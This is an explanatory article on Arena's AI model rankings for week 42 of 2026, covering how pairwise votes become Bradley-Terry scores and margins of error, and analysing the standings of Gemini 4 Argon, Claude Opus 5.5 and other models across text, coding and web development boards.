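# Arena's AI model rankings for week 42 of 2026

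## How Arena turns votes into rankings

In the week of 12 to 18 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was first in Arena's overall ranking of AI chat models, with a score of 1525. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 1507. In a separate ranking for programming questions, Kimi K3 Max, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came tenth with 1540.

Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed AI models, read both answers and vote for the better one. The company behind it fits a statistical model to the votes to give each AI model a score, then ranks the models by score. The October figures appear in NetEase's *国产模型多领域站稳中上游* (roughly, "Chinese models are holding the upper middle in several fields", 2026), a reprint of a weekly digest by the Chinese technology outlet IT Home.

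### From student project to company

Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, when both were doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley. They ran it under the research organisation LMSYS and worked closely with the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica, according to Contrary Research, a firm that writes for investors. After three months, the site had about 53,000 votes on 22 models, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023).

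In the spring of 2025 the three turned the project, by then called LMArena, into a company. It raised $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation that Sacra, another investment research firm, gives as $1.7 billion, and shortened its name to Arena at the end of that month. It makes money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. On 29 June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. The same day, The Next Web (2026) reported more than 10 million two-answer comparisons, so the 82 million may include other kinds of votes. Neither total is much of a guide to how firm any one ranking is, since Gemini 4 Argon's first place in October rested on 4,892 votes.

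### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. A user types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers without naming the models. The user picks the better answer or calls a tie. The site reveals the names only after the vote, according to Arena's *How It Works*. The user can continue the conversation, but the site picks two new models for the next round.

Arena hides the models' names because a voter who knows that an answer comes from a famous company may vote for the company instead of the answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed do not count towards the rankings, and neither do votes in side-by-side mode, where users choose the two models themselves.

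*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that set out the method, justifies it by the need for live, fresh and varied questions from real users. A fixed test becomes less useful because its questions eventually end up in training data, and a stream of new prompts avoids that. However, nobody controls what people ask or how carefully they judge.

Arena picks the models for each battle at random, within limits. Its rankings policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires every battle to include at least one publicly available model and at least a fifth of battles to be between public models only. The other battles can include unreleased models that developers are testing under codenames. Public models usually have equal chances of selection.

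Arena excludes some votes before it calculates the rankings. It tightened two filters in July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. One removes some of the copies of identical prompts that appear very often, and this excludes around 10% of votes. The other removes conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, and this excludes less than 4%.

### From votes to scores

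Arena moved from Elo, the rating system that chess players use, to a related method, the Bradley-Terry model, in December 2023, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). IT Home still calls the scores "ELO". An Elo rating changes after each game, so it depends on the order of the games. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) contrast such running scores with batch scores, which are calculated from all the results at once. If the models have fixed underlying strengths, batch scores converge on them as votes accumulate, while running scores keep fluctuating but adapt faster when conditions change.

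The Michigan researchers ran four ranking methods on the same votes and found that the methods could produce different rankings. They also urged caution when some models have far more comparisons than others, which is normal on Arena.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a single number, and the gap between two numbers fixes how often voters should prefer one model to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score A − score B)/400))

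The odds that model A beats model B are 10^(d/400), where d is A's score minus B's. A 400-point lead therefore means ten expected wins for every loss, and equal scores mean even odds. The fitting procedure chooses the scores that make the full set of recorded votes most probable.

| Lead in points | Predicted preference rate | A pair with about that gap on the text ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | Claude Opus 5.5 (2nd) over Gemini 3.8 Flash (8th), week 42 |
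| 18 | 52.6% | Gemini 4 Argon (1st) over Claude Opus 5.5 (2nd), week 42 |
| 37 | 55.3% | Gemini 4 Argon (1st) over Kimi K3 Max (16th), week 42 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1st place over roughly 120th, mid-November 2026 |

Most battles between models near the top are close to even, and a model ranked sixteenth can still win about 45% of its battles against the leader.

Because score gaps add up, Arena can compare two AI models that voters have rarely compared directly. If A leads B by 18 points and B leads C by 19, A leads C by 37, regardless of the direct votes between A and C. Arena needs this because its text ranking listed 427 models in November 2026, which makes about 91,000 possible pairs. The method assumes that a single number can represent each model's strength. If voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could reproduce those preferences.

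Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, so a predicted rate of 52.6% is the share of wins plus half the share of ties. Counting ties this way pulls the scores together. In a version of the text ranking that Arena computes without ties, the gap between first and tenth place in mid-November is 36 points instead of 29. A comparison of the vote counts for the two versions suggests that ties make up about a quarter of the votes on leading models.

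Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to more common kinds of battles, so that long-serving models with tens of thousands of votes do not dominate the fit. It also applies style control, a correction for the length and formatting of answers. Outsiders can rerun much of this because Arena published its ranking code in December 2025 and releases part of its voting data.

### Margins of error

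Arena prints a ± figure beside each score, which gives a 95% confidence interval. Gemini 4 Argon's 1525 ±9 gives an interval from 1516 to 1534. If Arena collected fresh votes from the same sort of users many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score the model would approach as votes kept accumulating.

A model's margin can be estimated roughly from its number of votes. Suppose a model wins about half of its n battles against opponents whose scores are well established. The 95% uncertainty in its win rate is then about 0.98/√n. Near an even match, one percentage point of preference is worth about seven Arena points, so the margin is roughly 680/√n points. For Argon's 4,892 votes, the formula gives 9.7, close to the ±9 in the digest. By mid-November the model had 20,779 votes, for which the formula gives 4.7 and Arena printed ±5. Halving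 a margin takes about four times as many votes. A model with only 1,000 votes has a margin of a little over 20 points, which is more than the gap between first and second place.

Until July 2025, Arena calculated its margins of error by bootstrapping: it drew many random resamples of the votes, refitted the scores to each one and measured how much the scores varied. It then switched to a direct formula, after checking that the two methods gave nearly the same intervals. Both methods account only for random variation in who voted on what. If voters as a group reward the wrong things, more votes will narrow the intervals without correcting that error.

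If the errors in two models' scores are roughly independent, the margin of error on the gap between them is smaller than the sum of the two margins. For two scores at ±5 each, it is about ±7 (the square root of 5² + 5²). The gap can therefore be larger than chance would explain even when the intervals overlap slightly, so requiring the intervals to separate completely is a cautious test.

### Ranks and ties

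Arena's ranks used to account for the uncertainty in scores. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose confidence interval lay entirely above its own, so several models could share a place. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* shows a snapshot from October 2025 in which four models share first place, with scores from 1441 to 1451.

Arena changed the rule on 14 November 2025. Each model now has a raw rank, which is simply its position when Arena sorts the scores, and no two models share one. Next to it stands a rank spread, running from the best rank the model could have to the worst:

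- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower endpoint is above this model's upper endpoint
- worst rank = 1 + the number of models whose upper endpoint is above this model's lower endpoint

The best rank in the spread is therefore the same as the old rank. By mid-November, for example, the leader was Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer Google model that Arena listed just ahead of Argon. Its score of 1526 ±10 gives an interval from 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval starts above 1536, so Carbon's best rank is 1. Two other models have intervals that reach above 1516, so its worst rank is 3.

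Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a looser test than whether their score intervals overlap. In mid-November, the fourth-placed model scored 1507 ±6, so its interval ended at 1513, entirely below the interval of first-placed Carbon. But the fourth-placed model's rank spread ran from 3 to 10, and Carbon's ran from 1 to 3. Both include 3, so the two models were tied under the rule as worded. Comparing the score intervals directly seems better.

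IT Home prints the raw rank and the margin but not the spread. It tells readers in a note that gaps within the margin of error count as ties. That is sensible advice, but it is easy to forget when each model has its own rank in the table beside the note.

### Four rankings that look alike

The digest covers several of Arena's rankings, and the same model can appear in more than one of them with very different numbers. IT Home's "comprehensive list" is Arena's text board, which includes chat battles on every subject. For the coding category, Arena repeats the calculation using only the text board's battles whose prompts concern programming. In October 2025, Arena narrowed the category by removing prompts that only looked like code, such as text with markdown formatting.

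Arena's web development board, Code Arena: WebDev, has its own battles. Two unnamed models each build a web page or app to the user's request, and the user votes on the results. Arena says the models build whole sites and debug them along the way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, says on its page *Text Arena (Coding)* that users also vote on apps with errors.

The agent board, which opened in June 2026, ranks models by how they perform on long tasks with tools, not by pairwise votes. Arena collects signals such as whether the user marks a task as a success. It uses them to estimate how much each model raises or lowers the results, and reports the estimates as percentages rather than Arena scores.

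The other three are easy to confuse because they all use four-digit scores of about the same size, but scores from different rankings can't be compared directly. In week 42, Kimi K3 Max scored 1488 on the text board, 1540 in the coding category and 1654 on the web development board. Its web development score was the highest of the three, but it ranked tenth in coding and only fourteenth in web development. The Bradley-Terry model determines only the gaps between scores within one ranking, so adding 200 points to every model on a board would not change any prediction. The overall level is a convention, and the opponents, the prompts and quite possibly the voters differ from board to board.

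Score gaps are also hard to compare across boards. On the web development board, 184 points separated first place from nineteenth, while on the text board, 37 points separated first from sixteenth. Perhaps a broken web page is easier to recognise than a slightly worse paragraph. A 20-point lead predicts the same preference rate on either board, but it is a much larger share of the spread among the top models on the text board.

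### Reasoning settings and the preliminary label

Many names in the tables end in medium, high, xhigh or max. These are reasoning settings, which determine how much computation a model may use before it answers. Arena treats each setting as a separate competitor. Claude Opus 5.5 at high came second on the text board, and the same model at max led the web development board.

How much a model's setting matters depends on the task. On the web development board, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (a smaller Anthropic model) scored 1774 at xhigh and 1715 at high. If those scores are right, voters would prefer the xhigh version to the high version about 58% of the time. The effect looks much weaker in chat, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1504 at high and 1498 in the entry without a suffix, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1501 and 1494. Anyone comparing two companies' models should check that the settings are at least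 similar, because a difference in setting can be larger than the difference between the models.

Arena lists a model once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. This minimum does not seem to apply to individual categories, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol ranked eighth in coding in week 42 with 911 votes. If a developer tested the model anonymously before release, many of the votes behind its initial score date from that period. Since September 2025, Arena has also labeled such scores "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes after its public release.

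A developer can also offer an unreleased model openly on Arena and have its score listed at once, labelled preliminary, provided that the identical model is fully released to the public within two weeks. The label means that the score may change as the mix of users and prompts shifts. IT Home's tables have no column for the label, so readers of the digest cannot tell which scores are preliminary.

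### Votes from direct chats

Battles used to be the only source of votes for these rankings. Arena also has a direct-chat mode, where the user picks one model and talks to it, as with most chatbots. In March 2026, Arena began an experiment that turned 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles. Partway through a conversation, the user would see replies from two randomly drawn models and could choose between them. Arena began counting these votes on 12 May 2026, and over the following month it gradually added the ones it had collected since March. Its FAQ still says that direct mode has no voting, which is out of date.

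The new votes narrow the margins of error faster because there are more of them. They also change what the rankings measure. Direct chats include earlier conversation and tend to have longer and harder prompts, with more coding and detailed instructions. Arena drops cases where the user skips the vote, so every vote from this source is a clear choice for one model, whereas ordinary battles produce many ties.

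Arena found two biases in the new data. Voters favoured the answer on the left of the screen, and they favoured models from the same developer as the model they had already been talking to. To correct for this, it added two terms to the Bradley-Terry fit on the text board and on its boards for search, images and documents. In outline, the calculation became:

log-odds that A wins = (score gap × ln 10 / 400) + left-side bonus + same-developer bonus

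The left-side bonus applies only to battles that came out of direct chats, and the same-developer bonus applies only when one of the models has the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier turns. The fit estimates both bonuses and the models' scores together from the votes. A model's score no longer rises for the part of a win that the bonuses explain.

The same-developer bias looks more serious than the left-side bias. Because the site draws both models at random, each should appear on the left about half the time, so a left-side bonus mostly adds noise. A same-developer bonus does not even out, because it helps the companies whose models people already choose to chat with. Without a correction, popularity would affect the ranking. Arena corrects for this with a single average bonus, so if the real effect is stronger for some developers than for others, part of it would remain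 in the scores. Arena gave no figures for the size of either bias when it announced the change.

### Who made the "week 42" list

IT Home opened its 19 October digest by reporting that Arena had released a ranking for week 42 of 2026. The news site DoNews ran much of the same text that day in its report on Arena's weekly list, *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026).

Arena itself does not appear to publish a weekly ranking. Its changelog has entries for six of the seven days from 12 to 18 October, but nearly all are notices that a model was added to a leaderboard, and none is a weekly ranking. Its news posts include a monthly roundup for March 2026 but nothing weekly, and the posts it lists under research, up to 12 November, include no weekly series either. The leaderboards change whenever new scores come in. In April 2026 Arena also released the full history of its published rankings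 as a dataset, so anyone can make a snapshot for a given date. IT Home almost certainly does something like this each week and adds the week number itself.

The "week 42" label can also mislead because the scores draw on votes from a model's whole time on the site, not just that week. Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked seventh, had received 84,095 votes since joining the text board in February. Gemini 4 Argon had been on the board for less than three weeks, since 30 September.

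## Gemini 4 Argon in first place

Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard in week 42. Its lead was larger than chance would explain, but so small that few users would notice the difference. Most other models near the top had scores too close to rank with confidence.

The table below gives IT Home's top ten, as NetEase reprinted it. The words in brackets are reasoning settings. Prices are in dollars per million tokens (words or pieces of words), first for the text a customer sends and then for the text the model writes.

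| Rank | Model | Developer | Score | Votes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Google | 1525 ±9 | 4,892 | $2 / $10 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | Anthropic | 1507 ±8 | 6,272 | $4 / $20 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | Anthropic | 1504 ±3 | 79,415 | $5 / $25 |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5 (high) | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 40,026 | $10 / $50 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 65,192 | $5 / $25 |
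| 6 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Anthropic | 1501 ±6 | 13,063 | $10 / $50 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1498 ±3 | 84,095 | $5 / $25 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | Google | 1497 ±5 | 31,437 | $0.75 / $3.75 |
| 9 | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | Meta | 1494 ±6 | 14,694 | $1.25 / $4.25 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1494 ±4 | 66,315 | $5 / $25 |

Anthropic has seven of the ten entries, though two of its models appear twice at different settings. OpenAI has none. Second place is 18 points behind first but only 13 points ahead of tenth.

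### Testing the lead

Argon's score has a margin of error of ±9 points, and Claude Opus 5.5's has a margin of ±8. If the errors are independent, the margin on the 18-point gap between the models is √(9² + 8²), or about ±12, so the 95% interval for Argon's true lead is about 6 to 30 points. If the two models were equally strong, a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

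The printed figures are whole numbers, so the real gap could be as small as 17 and its margin nearly 13, but the gap would still exceed the margin. The errors may also not be quite independent, because one calculation produces all the scores. In the worst case, the two margins add up to ±17, just under the printed gap of 18.

Argon was also chosen for this test only after it had come first, and the highest of several hundred noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Allowing for all nine rivals in the top ten raises the figure of three in a thousand to about three in a hundred. That is still fairly good evidence of a lead, but the true lead is probably a little under 18 points.

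The reasoning settings are a more serious complication. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a report by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists high as Argon's top setting. Anthropic also offers Claude Opus 5.5 at max, but the text board had only the high version. For two older Claude models, the high version scored 6 or 7 points above the entry without a suffix in chat. If max gave Opus 5.5 a similar gain over high, Argon's lead would shrink to 11 or 12 points, about the size of the margin of error. The votes therefore support a lead over Opus 5.5 at high, but are weaker evidence of how Argon would compare with it at max.

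With an 18-point lead, Argon should win about 52.6% of its battles with Claude Opus 5.5, counting each tie as half a win. The interval for the lead puts that rate between 50.9% and 54.3%. If a quarter of the votes are ties, Argon would win about 40 of 100 battles, lose 35 and tie 25. Someone who tried both models for an afternoon probably couldn't tell which one Arena's voters prefer.

### IT Home's 30-point rule

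IT Home, however, says the gaps among the table's first four models are all under 30 points and treats them as within the margin of error.

Margins of error shrink as votes accumulate, so no single threshold fits every pair of models. Thirty points would be about right for two models with about 1,000 votes each, but Argon had nearly five times as many and Claude Opus 5.5 more than six times. The two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 have around 80,000 votes each, and the margin on the gap between them is only about ±4, so even their 6-point difference is probably real. Under a consistent 30-point rule, the first eight models in the table would tie with Argon for first place.

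This seems to be a habit. In July, IT Home's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) (roughly, "Weekly ranking of large AI models") called the first five models tied because less than 30 points separated them. But the second and fifth were 10 points apart with margins of ±4 each, which gives a margin of about ±6 on the gap, so they were not tied. IT Home's standing note to go by the margin of error is a better guide than its commentary.

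### A tie in coding

Argon also ranked first in the coding category, with 1562 ±17, but it was statistically tied with Claude Fable 5, which was second with 1551 ±7. The gap is 11 points with a margin of √(17² + 7²), or about ±18, so Argon's true lead could be anywhere from −7 to 29 points.

Argon's coding lead over the models in second to ninth place is not statistically clear, mainly because it has too few coding votes. Only 1,233 of its battles, about a quarter of the total, counted as coding, while Fable 5 had 10,404. For an 11-point lead over Fable 5 to be clear, Argon's margin of error would have to fall by half, which takes about four times as many coding votes.

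IT Home wrote that Argon "continued to lead" the coding category, but its later digests do not show whether this was true. The digest for week 47, in late November, has no coding table because the coding data did not arrive with the rest of the snapshot.

### The release

Google announced the model on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work in large organisations and defence against cyberattacks, and said it was "rolling out soon". According to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026), only a very limited group of testers had access at first, with a focus on cyber defence. Subscribers to Google's top plan, AI Ultra, were to follow. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model* (Kitson, 2026) identified the first users as trusted defenders in the Fairwind Program, a limited-access scheme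 that Google DeepMind and Google Cloud run together.

Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October, according to Google's developer changelog and a second post with the same short title, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That post announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. A Reuters report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), says the release was on a Wednesday, but 13 October was a Tuesday and Slashdot posted the item that day. Reuters described the release as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays and a change of leadership at DeepMind.

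Google describes the model as "available for everyone" in the title of its page. In the Gemini app, that meant subscribers to the AI Pro and AI Ultra plans, according to Newsroom America's summary, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). According to Google figures in the summary, the company's engineers who used Argon submitted over 35% more code written with AI agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. Google also reported that outside testers who sought dangerous biological help from the model got it on less than 1% of the sub-tasks they tried.

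Arena added Argon to its text, web development and agent boards on 30 September, the day of the announcement. In week 42 it ranked outside the top six in web development. For the first 13 of the 19 days from 30 September to the end of week 42, the general public could use the leading chat model only on Arena. If Arena listed Argon under its rule for unreleased models, Google met the two-week deadline for full release with a day to spare.

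If Arena also kept to its usual minimum of 1,000 votes, at least a fifth of Argon's 4,892 votes came from before the announcement, when the model would have run under a codename. Whether such testing favours large developers is disputed. IT Home called Gemini 3.8 Flash's score preliminary in its week 36 digest, but did not describe Argon's score that way in week 42.

### Price and cost per task

The price in IT Home's table, $2 for input and $10 for output, was an introductory offer. Google scheduled it to double after 30 November to $4 and $20, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. The DoNews article *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (roughly, "Gemini 4 series takes the top three places on Arena's text board"; 杨, 2026) put Argon's cost at about $8 per million tokens for a mix of input and output, half that of Opus 5.5, but that comparison held only during the discount.

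A price per token is also an incomplete guide to what a model costs to use, because some models write far more than others to do the same job. Artificial Analysis measured the cost of an average task in its test suite:

| Model | Average cost per task | Average output per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high), introductory price | $1.99 | 62,000 tokens |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high), standard price | $3.98 | 62,000 tokens |
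| GPT-6 Astra (max) | $3.26 | 27,000 tokens |

Argon wrote more than twice as much as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. At its discounted introductory price, Argon still cost about 40% less per task than Astra, but at full price it costs about 20% more. Even with the discount, Argon cost 2.7 times as much per task as OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Results on other tests

Artificial Analysis combines its tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. At launch Argon scored 53, level with GPT-6 Astra and one point above GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above the smaller Flash class, had scored 30.

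Arena's voters rated Argon above GPT-6 Astra. Astra had been on the text board since 11 September and was outside the top ten in week 42, so it was at least 31 points behind Argon. With that gap, Argon would be expected to win at least 54% of battles between them. The index scores models on set tasks, while Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts.

Argon's most unusual result was on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It got 50% of the questions right, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, but its hallucination rate was 15%, against 51% for Astra. Artificial Analysis takes this to mean that Argon is much more willing to admit that it does not know. If the rate is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining, then out of 100 questions Argon would get 7 or 8 wrong and decline about 42, while Astra would get 19 wrong and decline 18. Subtracting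 wrong answers from right ones leaves the two almost level, which fits the overall scores that Artificial Analysis reports, 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Argon also did well on some tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. It came first on AutomationBench-AA with 78%, seven points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5, but scored 57% on Terminal Bench 4, behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

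Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the index but scored lower on version 5.0. In a table of test results that Google DeepMind published in November, Argon has 50 on that version, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Claude Opus 5.5 58. Argon came closer to Opus 5.5 on the Vals Index, which covers finance, law, tax and coding, with 69.2% to Opus 5.5's 70.2% in the same table. Google had claimed first place on the Vals Index when it released Argon in October.

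These comparisons are fairly credible because Google published them about its own model. On GraphWalks, a test of working through very long inputs, Argon scored 84.2% and GPT-6 Astra 71.8%. On the mathematics test RiemannBench, Argon scored 76%, the highest of the five models in the table. On FrontierSWE 2, a test of coding by agents, it scored 55%, the lowest of the five. A model with these scores could easily lead a chat ranking without clearly leading in coding.

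### Who led before and after

Anthropic's models held first place on the text board before Argon arrived, but their leads were too small to be meaningful. Claude Fable 5 was first in early July and again in early September, both times just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in late September with 1509 points, according to 杨, who dates its release to 27 September. Arena's changelog lists it on the text board from 25 September, five days before Argon, so it led for five days at most.

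| Week | First | Second | Gap | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–12 July | Claude Fable 5, 1505 ±8 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1504 ±4 | 1 | ±9 |
| 31 August – 6 September | Claude Fable 5, 1507 ±5 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1505 ±4 | 2 | ±6 |
| 12–18 October | Gemini 4 Argon, 1525 ±9 | Claude Opus 5.5, 1507 ±8 | 18 | ±12 |
| 9–15 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1526 ±10 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1522 ±5 | 4 | ±11 |
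| 16–22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 ±10 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1520 ±5 | 7 | ±11 |

Of the five leads in the table, only Argon's in October is larger than its margin.

Argon lost first place to another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon. 杨 dates Carbon's arrival to 29 October, but IT Home's digest for week 46 says Carbon debuted in first place in the week of 9 to 15 November, so the earlier date may be wrong. This time, IT Home was correct to call the two models tied.

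Argon's score fell from 1525 in October to 1520 in late November. The drop is well within the original margin, and some decline is normal for a model that reached first place partly by luck. Argon gained about 22,000 votes between the two dates, all after its public release. Those votes alone would have to give a score of about 1519 to bring the overall score to 1520. The same calculation gives about 1505 or 1506 for Claude Opus 5.5. These estimates are rough because Arena weights its votes and refits all scores together, but they provide a second test of the October result using new votes. Argon still leads in this test, by about 13 points with a margin of about ±8.

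A third Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, entered in third place in week 47 with a score of 1513 ±9, giving Google the top three places. Neon was only 2 points ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder, at 1511 ±6, so its third place was uncertain. The order of the three Google models was also uncertain, since Neon was 7 points behind Argon and the margin on that gap was about ±10.

Carbon's first place may stay uncertain for some time. Its vote count fell from 4,273 in week 46 to 4,262 in week 47, while Argon's rose by more than 6,000. Arena seems to have stopped or nearly stopped selecting Carbon for battles, and without new votes its margin of error will not narrow. Carbon scores 59 to Argon's 50 on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, a much wider gap than in Arena's voting.

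## Claude Opus 5.5, second in text and first in web development

Claude Opus 5.5 came second on Arena's text board in week 42 and first on its web development board. Its lead in web development was statistically clear. In text, it was tied with the four models below it.

### The model and its settings

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, though DoNews gives the date as 27 September. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model matches Claude Fable 5.1 on most work. Fable 5.1 costs more than twice as much per token. Arena listed Opus 5.5 for web development on 23 September and for text on 25 September.

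Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, Opus 5. The new model also needs fewer tokens for the same job, so Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* puts the total saving at about 40% on typical work. A fast mode runs up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

The default reasoning setting on the older Claude Opus 4.8 was high, and the xhigh and max settings used more tokens to get better results. If Opus 5.5 has the same default, Arena's text board tests the setting most people use, while the web development board tests the one that uses the most tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports that Opus 5.5 generated 260 million tokens at max in its test suite, compared with a median of 88 million for comparable models.

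More computation doesn't always improve a model's score. Anthropic ran most of its own tests of Opus 5.5 at the max setting but reported Terminal Bench 4 at xhigh, where the model scored highest. Opus 5 also did worse at max on some benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

Running at max does not seem to have helped Opus 5 in chat either. In early September, IT Home's table had the high version ninth on the text board with 1493 points. Arena had added the max version in July, but it was not in the top ten, so if Arena still listed it, it scored 1492 or less. Opus 5.5 might therefore have been no closer to Argon at max than it was at high.

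### Second place in text

Opus 5.5 scored 1507 ±8, which put it 3 points (about ±9) ahead of third place and 6 points (±10) ahead of sixth. Its lead exceeded the margin of error only over models in seventh place or lower, and only barely over seventh.

The score has held up well. In late November it was 1506 ±6, with almost three times as many votes, according to IT Home. By then the model had slipped to fifth because two newer models from Google and one from Meta had entered above it.

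### First place in web development

These models led the web development board in week 42, according to NetEase's reprint of the digest. Their scores from four weeks later come from IT Home.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Week 42 | Votes | Mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | 1813 ±15 | 2,294 | 1815 ±12 |
| 2 | GPT-6 Astra (max) | OpenAI | 1786 ±11 | 5,189 | 1764 ±9 |
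| 3 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (xhigh) | Anthropic | 1774 ±15 | 2,323 | 1772 ±10 |
| 4 | GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | OpenAI | 1755 ±15 | 2,102 | 1743 ±10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Anthropic | 1744 ±9 | 6,663 | 1742 ±8 |
| 6 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (high) | Anthropic | 1715 ±11 | 3,984 | 1715 ±8 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max 0902 was tenth with 1674, so the models in seventh to ninth place scored between 1674 and 1715. Argon, the leading chat model, was outside the top six, so it was at least 98 points behind Opus 5.5. At that gap, voters should prefer Opus 5.5's pages to Argon's at least 64% of the time. In mid-November, Argon was outside the top ten.

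Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 27 points (±19), and later votes widened the lead. Astra had entered the leaderboard in first place in early September with 1797 ±24 and had fallen to 1764 by mid-November, a drop too large to be due to chance. The votes cast after week 42 would have to put Astra at about 1730 on their own to lower its overall score that much. The four Claude entries in the table moved by 2 points or less, so the scale as a whole did not shift.

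Astra may do worse against the newest models than its overall score implies, or early users may have liked it more than later ones did. Either way, its second place in October was less secure than the ±11 suggested. By mid-November Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 8 points ahead of it, a statistical tie.

Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2 at xhigh, had taken first place by then with a score of 1838 ±21. Its 23-point lead over Opus 5.5 was within the margin of error of about ±24, though IT Home called the lead clear. A week later the lead was 5 points. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token, so Opus 5.5 is probably the better buy for this kind of work.

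IT Home calls this the front-end board because it covers the part of a website that users see and click on. In July 2026, Arena opened a separate leaderboard for full-stack work, which also includes the server and database behind the page. The software that runs a model can also affect its results. That month, Arena's code board listed GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, with the label "codex-harness", which means the entry tested OpenAI's coding tool Codex along with the model. None of the six models in the table has that label.

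### How far apart the models are

The leading models are much further apart in web development than in chat. Of the three rankings, coding has the smallest gaps between models.

| Ranking, week 42 | First to sixth | Preference for first over sixth | First to tenth | Preference for first over tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text board | 24 points | 53% | 31 points | 54% |
| Coding category | 14 points | 52% | 22 points | 53% |
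| Web development board | 98 points | 64% | 139 points | 69% |

Random error explains little of this. If six equally good models had the same margins of error as the web development leaders, their scores would typically span about 16 points by chance.

Reasoning settings explain more of the gap. Opus 5.5 ran at max in web development, while the sixth-placed entry, Claude Sonnet 5.5, ran at high. Sonnet 5.5 scored 59 points more at xhigh than at high, and Opus 5 had scored 27 points more at max than at high in early September. Adjusting by that much would cut the 98-point gap to roughly 40 to 70 points, still well above the 24 points on the text board.

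Claude Fable 5.1 allows a cleaner comparison because it also ran at max in web development. Opus 5.5 led it there by 69 points (±17), so voters should prefer Opus 5.5's pages about 60% of the time. In text, where Opus 5.5 ran at high and Fable 5.1 at max, Opus 5.5 led by only 6 points. Anthropic's claim that the two models perform at the same level fits the text votes but not the web development votes.

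### Why web development separates them

The gaps between models in web development more likely come from having to build a whole page that works than from the subject of programming. The coding category is strong evidence against the subject as the cause, because its voters also judge answers about programming but barely distinguish the top ten models. GPT-6 Astra was 8 points behind Opus 5.5 in coding, well within the margin of error, and 27 points behind in web development.

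The newest models also seem to have improved much more at long coding jobs than at conversation. The top six models in web development all joined the board between 2 September and 1 October. Opus 5 at max, which held first place before them, had 1688 points in early September, 125 fewer than Opus 5.5 had in week 42. The top score on the text board rose by only 18 points over the same period.

Other tests support this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 70.6% on Terminal Bench 4, a test of coding by agents, compared with 10.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. These are the company's own figures, but the way Anthropic ran the test is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

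Competitors may narrow the gaps. By late November, six of the top ten models in web development were new since week 42, and 29 points separated third place from tenth. The top two, both from Anthropic, were still at least 47 points ahead of the rest.

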